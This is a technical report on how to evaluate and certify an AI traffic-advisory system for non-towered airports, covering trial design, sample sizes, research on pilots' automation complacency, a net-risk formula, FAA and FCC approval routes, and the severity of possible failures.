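Much of the evidence on traffic displays, like the Manassas questionnaire, consists of pilots' opinions. In a 2016 AOPA poll, 456 of nearly 3,000 respondents (about 15%) said ADS-B In traffic information had helped them avoid a collision. Nobody can check how many of those encounters would have ended in one. If 15% of pilots would otherwise have collided, midair collisions would have been far more common before ADS-B In existed.

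Closest approach seems a more objective measure, but it also needs careful interpretation. The FAA trial compared the actual closest distance with the smallest distance the software predicted during the encounter. The actual distance was at least 10% larger in 93% of the encounters with the smallest predictions, but in only 49% of those with the largest. Part of that difference would appear even if the advice had no effect, because a prediction can be small due to a momentary error, and the actual distance will then usually be larger.

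Near midair collisions (NMACs) are probably the best main outcome for a trial at real airports, as long as they are counted from recorded tracks. Pilots could report more NMACs after the system is installed because it tells them about aircraft they would never have noticed. The developer should install the sensors before the messages begin and record all traffic, including aircraft without ADS-B Out, the same way throughout. An NMAC count misses some runway conflicts, such as two aircraft starting toward each other from opposite ends, so those need a separate count.

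Richard Theokas of Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, proposed to test whether ADS-B reduces near midair collisions at non-towered airports. For *Effect of ADSB on Near Mid-Air Collision Rates of GA Aircraft*, Theokas collected records of these incidents from around Daytona Beach and Prescott for years between 1996 and 2003. A flying school suits such a study because its aircraft and training are more uniform than those of private owners.

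### How large a trial has to be

Suppose there is one NMAC for every 10,000 takeoffs and landings without the system. That rate is only an assumption, and a developer would need to measure it first. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate, and at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates without and with the system, the number of operations needed in each arm is approximately

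$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.0001 and *p*₂ = 0.00005, *n* is about 470,000, and the expected number of NMACs is about 47 without the system and 24 with it. The table shows how quickly the required trial size changes with the outcome and the effect. Its first row uses an assumed rate for illustration, and its last uses Howell and King's midair collision rate for unequipped aircraft.

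| Outcome | Rate without the system | Reduction to detect | Operations in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft too close together on final | 1 in 500 | Half | 23,500 |
| NMAC | 1 in 10,000 | Half | 470,000 |
| NMAC | 1 in 10,000 | One fifth | 3.5 million |
| Midair collision | 0.3 in a million | Half | 157 million |

If each airport handles 50,000 operations a year, ten airports in each arm would take about one year to reach 470,000 operations per arm. Measuring the effect on midair collisions would take 31 years, even with a hundred airports in each arm.

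Even ten airports would probably be too few. The formula assumes that operations are independent, but airports differ in risk because of their runways, terrain and traffic mix. If the standard deviation of the airports' true NMAC rates is half the average rate, the usual formula for trials that assign whole sites gives 21 airports in each arm. The developer can reduce that number by comparing each airport with its own earlier record.

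A trial with staged encounters needs far fewer flights. About 16 pilots in each arm, with one encounter each, are enough to distinguish an 18% chance of seeing a head-on Cherokee in time from a 62% chance. The obvious plan is to run this trial first, with pilots who do not know when traffic will appear, and to try the system at many airports only if it clearly helps.

### Switching airports on in stages

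Comparing accidents or near mid-air collisions before and after installation can mislead because the rates change anyway. By the FAA's figures, the fatal accident rate in general aviation fell 21%, from 0.90 per 100,000 hours in fiscal year 2022 to 0.71 in 2023, after rising 20% the year before. A system introduced at the start of fiscal year 2023 would have appeared to prevent fatal accidents even if it had no effect.

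A staggered introduction avoids much of this problem. Every airport eventually gets the system, but the developer draws lots to decide when. Suppose 24 airports, each with 50,000 operations a year, join in four groups of six.

| Group | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | On | On | On | On |
| B | Off | Off | On | On | On |
| C | Off | Off | Off | On | On |
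| D | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |

In 15 months, the trial would record 750,000 operations with the system on and the same number with it off. That is more than the basic calculation requires, but the extra data is needed to estimate changes over time and differences between airports.

Suppose the airports in group A have ten NMACs in the first three months and four in the next three, while the other groups, still without the system, go from 30 to 24. The rate in those groups has fallen by 20% for other reasons, so group A would have been expected to have eight NMACs without the system. The estimated effect is therefore a 50% reduction, rather than the 60% suggested by group A's counts alone. Differences between counts this small could easily be due to chance, and the full analysis would combine all the groups and periods.

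While an airport is waiting for the system to go live, the system should run silently and record every message it would have sent. The developer can then compare what happened after silent and real warnings in similar situations. This removes most of the routine traffic from the comparison and shows whether pilots extended downwind, slowed down or went around more often when they heard the warning.

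The staggered plan also suits airports better than permanent assignment to a group without the system, because every airport eventually gets it. However, pilots who fly between airports could make the comparison misleading. A pilot based at a group A airport may come to expect advice and watch for traffic differently at a group D airport that has none. The developer should keep nearby airports in the same group and record which aircraft visit more than one airport.

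## Measuring automation complacency

An advisory system may help pilots avoid the aircraft it reports but make them less likely to notice the ones it misses. If the system reports most aircraft, a trial that counts near mid-air collisions across all traffic can show a net benefit even when this harm is serious, so developers have to measure the harm separately.

### Complacency, bias, reliance and compliance

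Automation complacency means checking less than the situation requires because an automated system seems to be monitoring it. Suppose the Apache's pilot used to look along final before turning base, but stops after the system has announced every straight-in arrival for a month. The pilot is complacent even if there is never an aircraft on final when the check is skipped.

Automation bias appears in the pilot's decisions. It includes commission errors, in which the pilot follows wrong advice, for example by landing because the system announced "Runway one seven clear" when a Piper Cub is on the runway. If the pilot landed because the system gave no warning about the Cub, that would be an omission error, which often results from complacency.

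In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to take no action when there is no alert. Either behavior may be right or wrong. A pilot complies by extending downwind on hearing "traffic, two-mile final", and relies on the system by not looking for traffic on final because the system is silent. A developer needs to measure both, because a pilot who responds well to every warning may still miss an aircraft that doesn't trigger one.

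### The laboratory experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either low or high throughout for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

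After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some people in the constant-reliability group had a consistently poor routine, so a poor record may not be enough to keep people checking. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the misses very efficiently whichever routine they had. A test in which pilots only watch for traffic would therefore probably find no complacency.

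In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays in scenarios where they could make omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco in which the alerting system announced an engine fire that did not exist. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them during preparation of five other indicators of a fire. Pilots may follow a traffic advisory less readily, because ignoring a real fire would usually be worse than losing a healthy engine. But the result shows that pilots may not use other evidence even when they know about it.

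*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares people's performance on identical events with and without an automated aid. Having the aid led people to miss events, and general inattention did not explain these omission errors. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. An advisory system could likewise help pilots notice the traffic it reports while making them more likely to miss traffic it doesn't report.

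Developers can often reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, so they need to know which error does more damage. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) divided 32 students into four groups. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which went out of range in 40 of the 80 test trials. In the table, a higher d′ means the students were better at distinguishing failures from normal readings.

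| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged, out of 40 | None | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms in 40 normal trials | None | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Average response time to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a correct alarm | No alarms | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

False alarms did more harm than misses. They made students slower to comply with correct alarms, as expected, but they also reduced reliance on the aid. Even when the aid was silent, students with the false-alarm aid followed the target less accurately than those with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Misses did not affect how quickly students responded to an alarm.

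Students with the miss-prone aid caught all but 5% of the failures it missed. But the researchers had told them what kind of error to expect, the aid missed four failures out of five, and the screen showed after every trial whether the student had been right. An advisory system that misses one aircraft in ten would give pilots far fewer reminders to check.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, reached a different conclusion about false alarms. Student pilots did a similar steering task while watching a traffic display with imperfect alerts. In one experiment, the alerts missed 10 of 46 conflicts and sounded in 10 of 34 safe encounters. In the other, which used a lower alert threshold, they missed 4 of 46 conflicts but sounded in 16 of 34 safe encounters. The pilots complied less with the second set of alerts,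 but their accuracy and steering were better.

The difference in false-alarm rates may explain the disagreement. The alerts sounded in about half of the safe encounters in the second experiment, compared with 80% of the normal trials in the students' false-alarm group. A moderate number of false alarms may be acceptable if it means fewer misses. In both laboratories, however, about half of all events warranted an alert. Near an airport, where conflicts are rare, the same false-alarm rate would make almost every alert false.

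Eye-tracking evidence is consistent with the idea that false alarms take attention from other tasks. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while flying a simulated uncrewed aircraft with a perfect aid, an aid prone to false alarms, one prone to misses, or no aid. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew people's eyes toward the instruments behind the alerts and away from their other tasks, which in a real cockpit would include looking out of the window.

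### What traffic displays do to lookout

A traffic display can improve one task at the expense of another. In *Use of traffic displays for general aviation approach spacing* (2007), 16 pilots flew a twin-engine Piper Aztec behind a Cessna 206. On visual approaches, they kept the assigned spacing more accurately with a display than without. But the display took attention from the instruments and the view outside. When pilots lost sight of the Cessna, the display helped them find it again only if it also showed other traffic. With that version, pilots looked at the display more often and had a higher workload.

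The most useful evidence on lookout comes from Jarvis's 2023 study for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, *Investigation into the Human Factors Effects of Electronic Conspicuity Devices*. These devices use ADS-B and several other systems, not all compatible, to let aircraft detect each other. Jarvis analyzed survey answers from 2,084 pilots and recorded the eye movements of four pilots in flight.

Jarvis calculated from the pilots' reported equipment that the average respondent's devices would detect about half of the other respondents' aircraft. The true share in the air is probably lower, because pilots without such devices had less reason to respond. Pilots with a receiver thought theirs would detect about six aircraft in ten. The larger problem was that pilots' estimates had almost no relation to what their own equipment could detect (a correlation of 0.07), so those with poor coverage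 were probably about as confident as those with good coverage.

The survey also asked how pilots felt when they saw an aircraft their device had not detected. Of those who answered, 56% said they were fine because they expected it, 20% were unnerved and 23% were cross with the other pilot. Jarvis treats the last two groups, together 43%, as evidence that pilots unconsciously expect full coverage. The unnerved pilots are better evidence than the cross ones, because a pilot who knows that coverage is incomplete can still resent people who do not buy the equipment.

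One of the recorded flights shows how a display can narrow a pilot's lookout. The pilot of a Robinson R66 helicopter, who did not know the purpose of the study, was scanning widely around the horizon until the display showed an aircraft straight ahead, 10 to 12 miles away. For the next 150 seconds, the pilot looked almost only at the display and the patch of sky where the aircraft should have been. Jarvis puts the realistic limit for seeing a light aircraft at about two miles, so the pilot could not have seen it for most of that time.

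The pilot and an instructor in the next seat also assumed that the radio calls they heard came from the aircraft on the display. After landing, they learned that the calls had come from a different aircraft, which did not appear on the display. It had been somewhere to their right, close enough that its pilot had the helicopter in sight. The displayed aircraft was probably a motor glider that had made no calls. Jarvis calls this mistake the "2-in-1" illusion. The crew took radio calls that should have warned them about a second aircraft as confirmation of the one they already knew about.

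Something similar may have happened on another flight, in the circuit at Turweston in England. The pilot and researcher both knew how incomplete the coverage was, but they attributed the calls they heard to displayed traffic. They then met an undetected aircraft coming the other way, perhaps 300 meters off at its closest.

The third flight suggests that displays are not to blame for every missed aircraft. An instructor searched thoroughly for three minutes in excellent visibility and repeatedly looked toward an approaching aircraft, but did not see it before it passed. The display had not shown it either. In the fourth flight, the pilot's traffic system detected so few light aircraft that the pilot treated it as a bonus and seldom looked at it. Six aircraft came within about a mile without appearing on the display, and the pilot kept up a normal lookout. Four flights are too few to show how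 common such cases are, but they suggest that a display may harm lookout more when it detects enough traffic to seem worth watching.

Accident reports are poor evidence of this effect because an investigator can establish that an aircraft had a traffic display, but can rarely tell whether its pilot would have looked outside more without one. Pilots' own accounts are more direct. One pilot told Jarvis that a student flying the circuit in the wrong direction had descended right in front of them. The student later explained, on the ground, that the circuit had seemed clear because nobody appeared on the display. The pilot who reported this had left their own device off because they were "only running circuits". Other respondents said that learning how much traffic was around made them look out more, though more described the opposite.

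### Whether checking less is a mistake

On one view, a pilot who checks a reliable system less often is behaving sensibly, because attention is limited and looking for an aircraft that the system will certainly report is a poor use of it, and researchers call this behaviour complacency only when something goes wrong. This view has some merit. The usual standard for good lookout is itself questionable, because pilots do not meet it even without automation. In *Is Pilots' Visual Scanning Adequate to Avoid Mid-Air Collisions?*, Colvin, Dodhia and Dismukes (2005) tracked commercial pilots' eyes in a light-aircraft simulator and found that their scanning did not resemble the recommended pattern.

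Air traffic controllers are a good example of skilled, selective checking. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and interviewed 12. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts flagged by a prediction tool were never conflicts, and that controllers had to learn to weed these out. Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time and knew where to be cautious, having "been caught out here before". These controllers check a tool where they know it is weak, rather than trusting or distrusting it as a whole.

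Pilots at a non-towered airport have much less opportunity to learn this. Suppose a pilot makes 200 turns to base a year, one in 100 of which involves a conflict, with a system that gives no false alarms. If the system covers 60% of conflicts, it will miss 0.8 a year on average. If it covers 90%, it will miss 0.2. The pilot may not see the aircraft that the system misses, so after a year the two systems could seem equally good.

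Controllers also work in teams that discuss their tools every day, while many private pilots fly alone. Looking outside less is reasonable only for pilots who know roughly which aircraft the system cannot detect, because others cannot judge the risk they are taking. Reviewing earlier experiments, Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep relying on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable even when they would do better to ignore it.

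### A test with an unreported aircraft

A developer can test whether pilots check less than they should by letting them use the system until it becomes routine and then presenting an aircraft that it does not report. The developer should randomly assign pilots to fly with or without the system. Eight weeks and at least 30 landings per pilot would be a reasonable starting point for the period of routine use, since some pilots fly only a few hours a month. During that period, the system should work as well as it would in normal service.

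Each pilot then makes what seems to be a routine flight with an instructor. An aircraft without ADS-B Out joins the pattern 500 feet above or below the pilot's altitude. Its crew and the instructor know the plan and can talk on a separate frequency. The pilots have agreed beforehand that staged traffic may appear, but they aren't told when. On half of the flights, the other aircraft announces itself on the CTAF, which tests whether the pilot notices that the call doesn't match any traffic the system has reported.

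| Measure | How to record it | Sign of complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sight the aircraft | The pilot calls out traffic, and GPS loggers give the distance | Pilots with the system see it later, or never |
| Outside scanning | Eye-tracking glasses | Less time looking out, or looking only where the system has reported traffic |
| Self-announcements | CTAF recordings | Fewer or less complete calls per landing |
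| Cross-checks | Cockpit video and audio | Turning base without looking along final, or not questioning a call that fits no reported aircraft |

Only a pilot's first encounter gives a clean result, because afterward the pilot will expect another. The developer therefore needs enough pilots to detect a difference from one encounter each. In the flight tests at Lincoln Laboratory described earlier, pilots without alerts saw the intruder in 56% of encounters. If using the system cut this rate to 28% for unreported aircraft, 45 pilots in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate fell only to 42%, the developer would need 196 in each group. Scanning and radio calls can be measured on every flight, so they may reveal a smaller change.

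The test needs a comparison group of pilots without the system, because a pilot who misses the staged aircraft may simply have been unlucky, as the instructor in the UK flight was. Judging pilots against the FAA's advice on scanning could not replace that group, because most would probably fail to follow it with or without the system.

A questionnaire would miss much of this. Pilots cannot report an aircraft they never noticed, and the helicopter crew learned of their mistake only from another pilot and flight data. None of the survey respondents described the 2-in-1 illusion, although it happened in at least one of the four recorded flights. Pilots do notice when a device helps, and 59% of those who answered the question believed that theirs had saved them from a collision or near miss at least once. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the survey gave no option for "never".

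Short trials also miss complacency, because it takes time to develop and because pilots trying a new system for an afternoon know that it is new and that someone is watching them. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, complacency took about 20 minutes to appear, with frequent events and constant work.

Trust can keep growing for much longer. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests of a small aircraft that could fly itself. Trust rose slowly during long stretches of good performance in cruise. Around takeoff and landing, the test pilot's hand hovered over the autopilot disengage switch. Only two pilots and three engineers rated trust, and they did so afterward from videos and graphs. The hand position is better evidence because a camera recorded it at the time.

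Current trials of AI advice are unlikely to settle the question. The Air Force study described earlier, for instance, did not test whether pilots look for an aircraft that the assistant has missed.

### Calculating the net risk

The test results can go into a simple formula for the collision risk with the system, compared with a risk of 1 without it:

$$R=c(1-e)+(1-c)(1+h).$$

Here *c* is the share of conflicts the system covers, *e* is the reduction in risk in those conflicts, and *h* is the added risk in the others, where pilots look less or make fewer calls. The system reduces total risk only if *h* is below *ce*/(1 − *c*), shown in the last column. The values are illustrative.

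| *c* | *e* | *h* | Risk from covered conflicts | Risk from other conflicts | Total risk | Highest safe *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 5.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the system nearly halves the total risk, although pilots are 50% more likely to collide with an aircraft it misses. In the last row, it raises the total risk by 22%, even though it helps in most conflicts.

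The Lincoln Laboratory tests give a rough idea of realistic values for *e* and *h*. Pilots failed to see the intruder in 14% of encounters with a TCAS display and 44% without an alert. If risk is proportional to the chance of not seeing the other aircraft, *e* is about 0.7. A pilot who stopped looking altogether would miss every unreported aircraft instead of 44% of them, so *h* could not exceed about 1.3. With those values, the system would reduce total risk as long as it covered more than about 65% of conflicts. If *e* were only 0.3, it would have to cover more than about 81%.

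That calculation suggests that high coverage matters more than perfect vigilance. It also shows that *h* depends on how well lookout worked in the first place. In the head-on encounter between two Cherokees, an unalerted pilot had only an 18% chance of seeing the other aircraft in time. Giving up looking would therefore raise the chance of missing it from 82% to 100%, which gives an *h* of 0.22.

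But pilots might make fewer radio calls, as they did at Manassas, as well as looking out less. The pilot of the unreported aircraft would then lose a warning too, and *h* could be higher than 1.3. The estimate of *e* is also generous because the pilots with TCAS were expecting an intruder.

Coverage is also easy to overestimate. About three quarters of the US general aviation fleet has ADS-B Out, but *c* should be the share of risk covered, and some aircraft without ADS-B Out also have no radio. Suppose a system covers 90% of conflicts and each remaining conflict is three times as dangerous as a covered one. The covered conflicts then account for only 75% of the original risk. With *e* at 0.6 and *h* at 0.5, the total risk is 0.68 of the original, rather than the 0.51 obtained by setting *c* to 0.9.

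The total also doesn't show who bears the risk. In the table's first row, pilots who use the system are safer overall, but each of them poses 50% more risk to the pilot of a Piper Cub that the system cannot detect. A regulator could reasonably reject that trade-off, or require the airport to find a way to detect the Cub.

### Remedies

Pilots need to know that the system does not detect every aircraft, but there is little reason to think a general warning changes where they look. The crew at Turweston knew the limits of their device and the survey results, and an unseen aircraft still surprised them. A specific warning at the right moment, such as "Traffic reported three miles south, position not confirmed", may do better because it gives the pilot something to look for, though nobody has yet shown that it works on a CTAF.

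The evidence for showing uncertainty is weaker than its popularity among designers might suggest. Wickens and Colcombe compared ordinary alerts with a version that added a "maybe" level for borderline conflicts, and found no overall benefit. In their first experiment, the extra level made pilots faster when the steering task was easy and slower when it was hard. A pilot on base is closer to the hard condition. Showing uncertainty about detected aircraft also gives the pilot no information about aircraft the system has not detected.

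Training with automation failures has better evidence behind it than any other remedy considered here. People kept checking when the automation's reliability varied, and the students who knew their aid missed failures and repeatedly saw it do so caught nearly all the misses. A developer should not make a live system fail on purpose, but an instructor can make a simulated one omit an aircraft that the pilot would expect it to report. The experiments were short, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last. Repeating the unreported-aircraft test a few months after training would show whether it persists.

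Prompting pilots to make their own calls is promising because it protects a source of information that does not depend on the system's sensors. For example, the system could remain silent while a pilot announces downwind, and ask for a position only when an aircraft on its display has not called. This approach has not been tested directly, and each prompt uses airtime, but the developer can easily try it by comparing calls per landing with prompts on and off. Prompts cannot reach the pilot of an aircraft without a radio, so they would reduce the added risk from fewer calls but not from poorer lookout.

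The recorded flights also suggest that a cockpit display should hide distant aircraft that pose no threat, which would remove the cause of the helicopter pilot's long search. A fixed limit of three miles would be too short, because an arrival at 180 knots covers three miles in a minute. The display should therefore keep showing any aircraft that will soon reach the pattern. It could show that aircraft's time to the runway and prompt the pilot to look for it only when it is close enough to see.

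## Finding the approval route

The evidence a developer needs for approval depends on where the system sits and what it is supposed to do. A warning such as "Two aircraft on final, runway one seven" could come from a ground station broadcasting on the CTAF, a tablet connected to the pilot's headset, or equipment installed in the instrument panel. In the United States, the ground station needs a radio license and probably FAA approval of its design. Installed equipment also needs FAA approval, but a private pilot can usually use the tablet without anyone's permission.

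### A ground station on the CTAF

The FCC licenses the station's radio, and its rule for unattended stations, section 87.219, seems to forbid the most useful form of the warning. The rule comes from the FCC's *Use of 112-118 MHz for Differential Global Positioning System (GPS) Correction Data* (1999), which also covers automated UNICOMs. An automated UNICOM "must transmit only in response to interrogating signals from aircraft". It must listen before transmitting, and no message may last more than a minute. Each non-towered airport may have only one. FindLaw gives the same wording as of January 2025, and the FCC asked to extend the rule's paperwork requirement in *Section 87.219, Automatic Operations* (2025).

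Under this rule, a station at Watsonville would have stayed silent unless one of the pilots had asked for traffic information, and a pilot who does not recognize a conflict has no reason to ask. NASA's broadcasts at Manassas, which went out every 20 seconds whether or not a pilot had requested them, would break the rule.

A developer has a few ways around this restriction, all with drawbacks. The FCC gives clicks of the microphone button as one example of an interrogating signal and leaves the list open, so a pilot's call on downwind could arguably count as another, although pilots address that call to each other and request nothing from the station. A person at the airport could instead listen to the system and pass on its warnings, because the restriction applies only to automated operation, but few airports have the staff. A developer who wants unprompted warnings should get a written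 answer or a waiver from the FCC before building the station.

FAA specialists who give airport advisories face no such restriction. In fast-changing weather, FAA instructions require them to broadcast new wind information that might help a landing pilot, without waiting for a request.

The warning's content is less of a problem. The FCC lets UNICOMs transmit "necessary safety information", which should cover a traffic warning. It is less clear that they could transmit an instruction such as "Extend downwind, follow the Cessna". The FAA's manual for pilots, quoted in Angle of Attack's *AIM DECODED*, lets UNICOM be used for air traffic control only to relay departure and arrival times, flight plan cancellations and clearances that a controller has arranged to send that way.

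An automated UNICOM may not give weather at an airport with a working FAA-certified automatic weather station, unless the FAA has certified the UNICOM too. At such an airport, an uncertified UNICOM could report the last two landings, as suggested earlier, but not the wind. A UNICOM that is allowed to give weather must introduce it with the word "advisory", though the rule doesn't require this for traffic.

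*Approval, Operation, and Oversight of Non-federal Systems* (2023), an FAA order on aviation equipment that the government does not own, describes the agency's part of the process. A developer should first ask the FAA whether the order covers a station that gives traffic warnings. If it does, FAA staff decide whether the proposal is worth assessing, then review the manufacturer's safety analysis, software assurance and test data. They may also audit the manufacturer. A new kind of system may need an airport willing to take part in the assessment, and even a promising proposal can stall if the FAA has no money to assess it.

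After the FAA approves the design, the airport signs an agreement on operation and maintenance, and an inspector visits before the station goes into service. On this route, FAA staff would therefore examine the software, but none of the assessment tasks in the order is specific to machine learning.

European and Australian rules focus more on the service than on the transmitter. EU law treats the information service at an aerodrome without air traffic control as an air traffic service, so its provider normally needs a certificate from the national authority. In Australia, an ordinary UNICOM can pass on basic information, but a radio service that also gives traffic information, as Ballina's used to, needs CASA certification. Under these rules, a developer would probably have to show who is responsible for the service as well as how the software performs.

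### A tablet in the cockpit

The FAA's *Use of Electronic Flight Bags* (2024) is the guidance for private flying. An electronic flight bag is a tablet or other display that shows information such as charts and manuals. The pilot needs no formal approval to use one as long as it does not replace required equipment or interfere with the aircraft's systems, and its information is current. The FAA also recommends that pilots consider the workload, plan for the device failing and learn when not to use it.

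This guidance is mainly about replacing paper, so it is a poor fit for traffic warnings such as "Two aircraft on final," which never had a paper version. But the circular is not law, and it does not forbid pilots from using such an app as a supplement. The FAA defines a portable device as one that receives no data from the aircraft's systems, so an app on such a device would need a portable ADS-B receiver or another outside source.

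Nobody outside the company has to examine the AI. ForeFlight's summaries of official notices show what a company may do on its own. In *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs*, Ryan (2026) reports that automated checks evaluate each summary, and the app shows only the original notice if the summary fails. Ryan mentions no FAA review. A traffic app could use a similar fallback, showing only the ADS-B position when its interpretation of a radio call fails a check.

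Under the FAA's *Authorization for Use of Electronic Flight Bags* (2024), airlines, charter companies and some other operators must also apply for an authorization called A061, which covers their devices, procedures and training. An app qualifies only if its failure would have a minor effect at worst. The FAA's list of acceptable apps includes "Basic Airborne and Surface Traffic Information" and audio transcription, but transcription may only supplement voice communication.

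A warning about two aircraft on final arguably goes beyond basic traffic information. If the FAA agreed, the developer would have to submit a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways the function could fail and how serious each failure would be. The FAA would then have to agree that no failure would be worse than minor. The agency also advises that apps should not distract crews with audible notifications, which a spoken warning might do. Charter pilots might therefore have to wait for the FAA to consider an app that private pilots are already using.

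### Equipment installed in the aircraft

A manufacturer of installed equipment can seek approval under a technical standard order (TSO), which sets minimum performance for one kind of equipment. Standards exist for receiving and displaying ADS-B traffic, but a system that also interprets calls on the CTAF would go beyond them. A TSO approval covers only the equipment, so the installer still needs approval to put it in an aircraft. If the installation is a major change to the aircraft's design, the installer may need a supplemental type certificate.

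The FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) may offer an easier route. This policy covers equipment that no regulation requires but that should make flying safer. It applies to small airplanes and helicopters but not to airliners, and the FAA names traffic advisory systems as candidates. The manufacturer proposes an industry standard for the design and evaluates what would happen if the equipment failed. If the worst effect is minor, the FAA can accept the manufacturer's signed statement that the equipment complies, and normally does not audit the factory.

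The evaluation has to assume that the equipment will fail, however unlikely that is. Equipment whose failure would have a serious effect therefore does not qualify for the easier, minor route. The FAA may also ask for a more thorough evaluation of complex systems or "unproven new technology", which could include the AI. On the minor route, the FAA has broad discretion over whether to examine the AI.

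The manufacturer must call the equipment supplemental in the installation instructions and state in the operating limitations that it is not a required system, may not substitute for one, and that "no operational credit" may be taken for it. An operator could not, for example, use the warning to justify flying in conditions that its rules would otherwise forbid. The FAA may also require a notice in the cockpit.

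Helicopter terrain warnings are a useful precedent. The FAA's list of accepted non-required systems for rotorcraft includes terrain advisory systems that do not meet the full standard for terrain warning equipment, as long as nobody uses them to satisfy a requirement for that equipment. A manufacturer of a traffic system could likewise seek approval based on a more modest claim. Systems not on the list may need a separate FAA paper explaining why they qualify.

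If a failure could be worse than minor, the manufacturer has to show that the equipment meets the FAA's airworthiness rules on system failures. That usually means more analysis, testing and FAA involvement.

### Binding rules and guidance

| Route | Binding | Guidance or agency policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ground station | FCC license and section 87.219; the operation and maintenance agreement once signed | FAA order on non-federal systems |
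| Tablet, private pilot | Rules on interference from electronic devices | Private operators' circular |
| Tablet, commercial operator | Interference rules; the terms of the A061 authorization | Commercial operators' circular |
| Installed equipment | Airworthiness and installation rules; the terms of the approval | 2016 policy on non-required equipment; circulars on system safety |

The difference is smaller in practice than in the table. For example, the FAA's order on non-federal systems is agency policy, but an airport that signs the operation and maintenance agreement is contractually bound to follow it. According to the FAA, the FCC will not license such a station without proof that the applicant has coordinated with the FAA.

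The routes differ in how they treat a retrained model. The FAA has to approve a change to a ground station before an airport uses it. For installed equipment, the approval covers a particular software revision, and a change that needs a new evaluation may also need a new part number. But a commercial operator can update an accepted tablet app without FAA review, unless the update significantly affects crew training, procedures or use. A private pilot can install any update without review. If retraining made the model worse at recognizing a straight-in call, pilots using the tablet app might be the first people outside the company to find out.

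The FAA's AI projects reported in 2026 do not address this. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, describes software that combines about 200 data streams to help the agency's traffic managers anticipate congestion. Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reports that the head of the FAA said in November that the agency was also exploring AI to help certify new aviation technology, but this would not create a rule for certifying AI itself. FAA and European guidance on machine-learned components is more relevant to a developer, but it does not replace any of these approval routes.

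### How serious each failure would be

The FAA classifies failures by their effect. A minor failure slightly reduces safety or adds a little to the pilot's workload, and a major one does so significantly. A hazardous failure greatly reduces safety or could seriously injure someone, and a catastrophic one would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people.

Each severity class has a maximum probability. The table uses the limits for the lightest class of airplane, typically single-engine piston airplanes weighing up to 6,000 pounds, from Advisory Circular 23.1309-1E, the FAA's guidance on system safety in small airplanes. The severities are judgments about an advisory system used near a runway, and the FAA could judge them differently.

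| Failure | Possible result | Severity | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops, and the pilot knows | The pilot goes back to looking and listening without it | Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| The system seems to work but gives no warning | A pilot who no longer checks final turns in front of an arrival | Major | 1 in 10,000 |
| Wrong position | The pilot looks west while the other aircraft arrives from the north | Major | 1 in 10,000 |
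| Wrong runway | Two aircraft try to land in opposite directions | Hazardous | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wrong maneuver | The pilot turns into the other aircraft | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The Apache has two engines, which puts it in the next class, where the limits for everything above minor are ten times stricter.

Advising the wrong runway is worse than reporting the wrong position because it can create a conflict where there was none, as conflicting runway advice twice did at Manassas. An automated station may have no staff on hand to divert the aircraft. Advising the wrong maneuver is worse still because the pilot may have only seconds to act and no time to check the advice.

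A missing warning is the hardest failure to classify. In the earlier example, a pilot has two conflicts a year and the system covers 90% of them. If the pilot flies 100 hours a year, the system misses an average of one conflict every 500 hours, which is 20 times the limit for a major failure. The developer could reply that the equipment did not fail, because the missed aircraft had no ADS-B Out and the manual excludes such aircraft. That may be formally correct, but a pilot who has stopped looking for traffic on final is in the same danger either way.

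An AI system can mishear a radio call even when all its hardware and software are working as designed. The FAA's policy on non-required equipment counts misleading information as a failure condition, so a developer cannot leave these errors out of the analysis just because no component failed.

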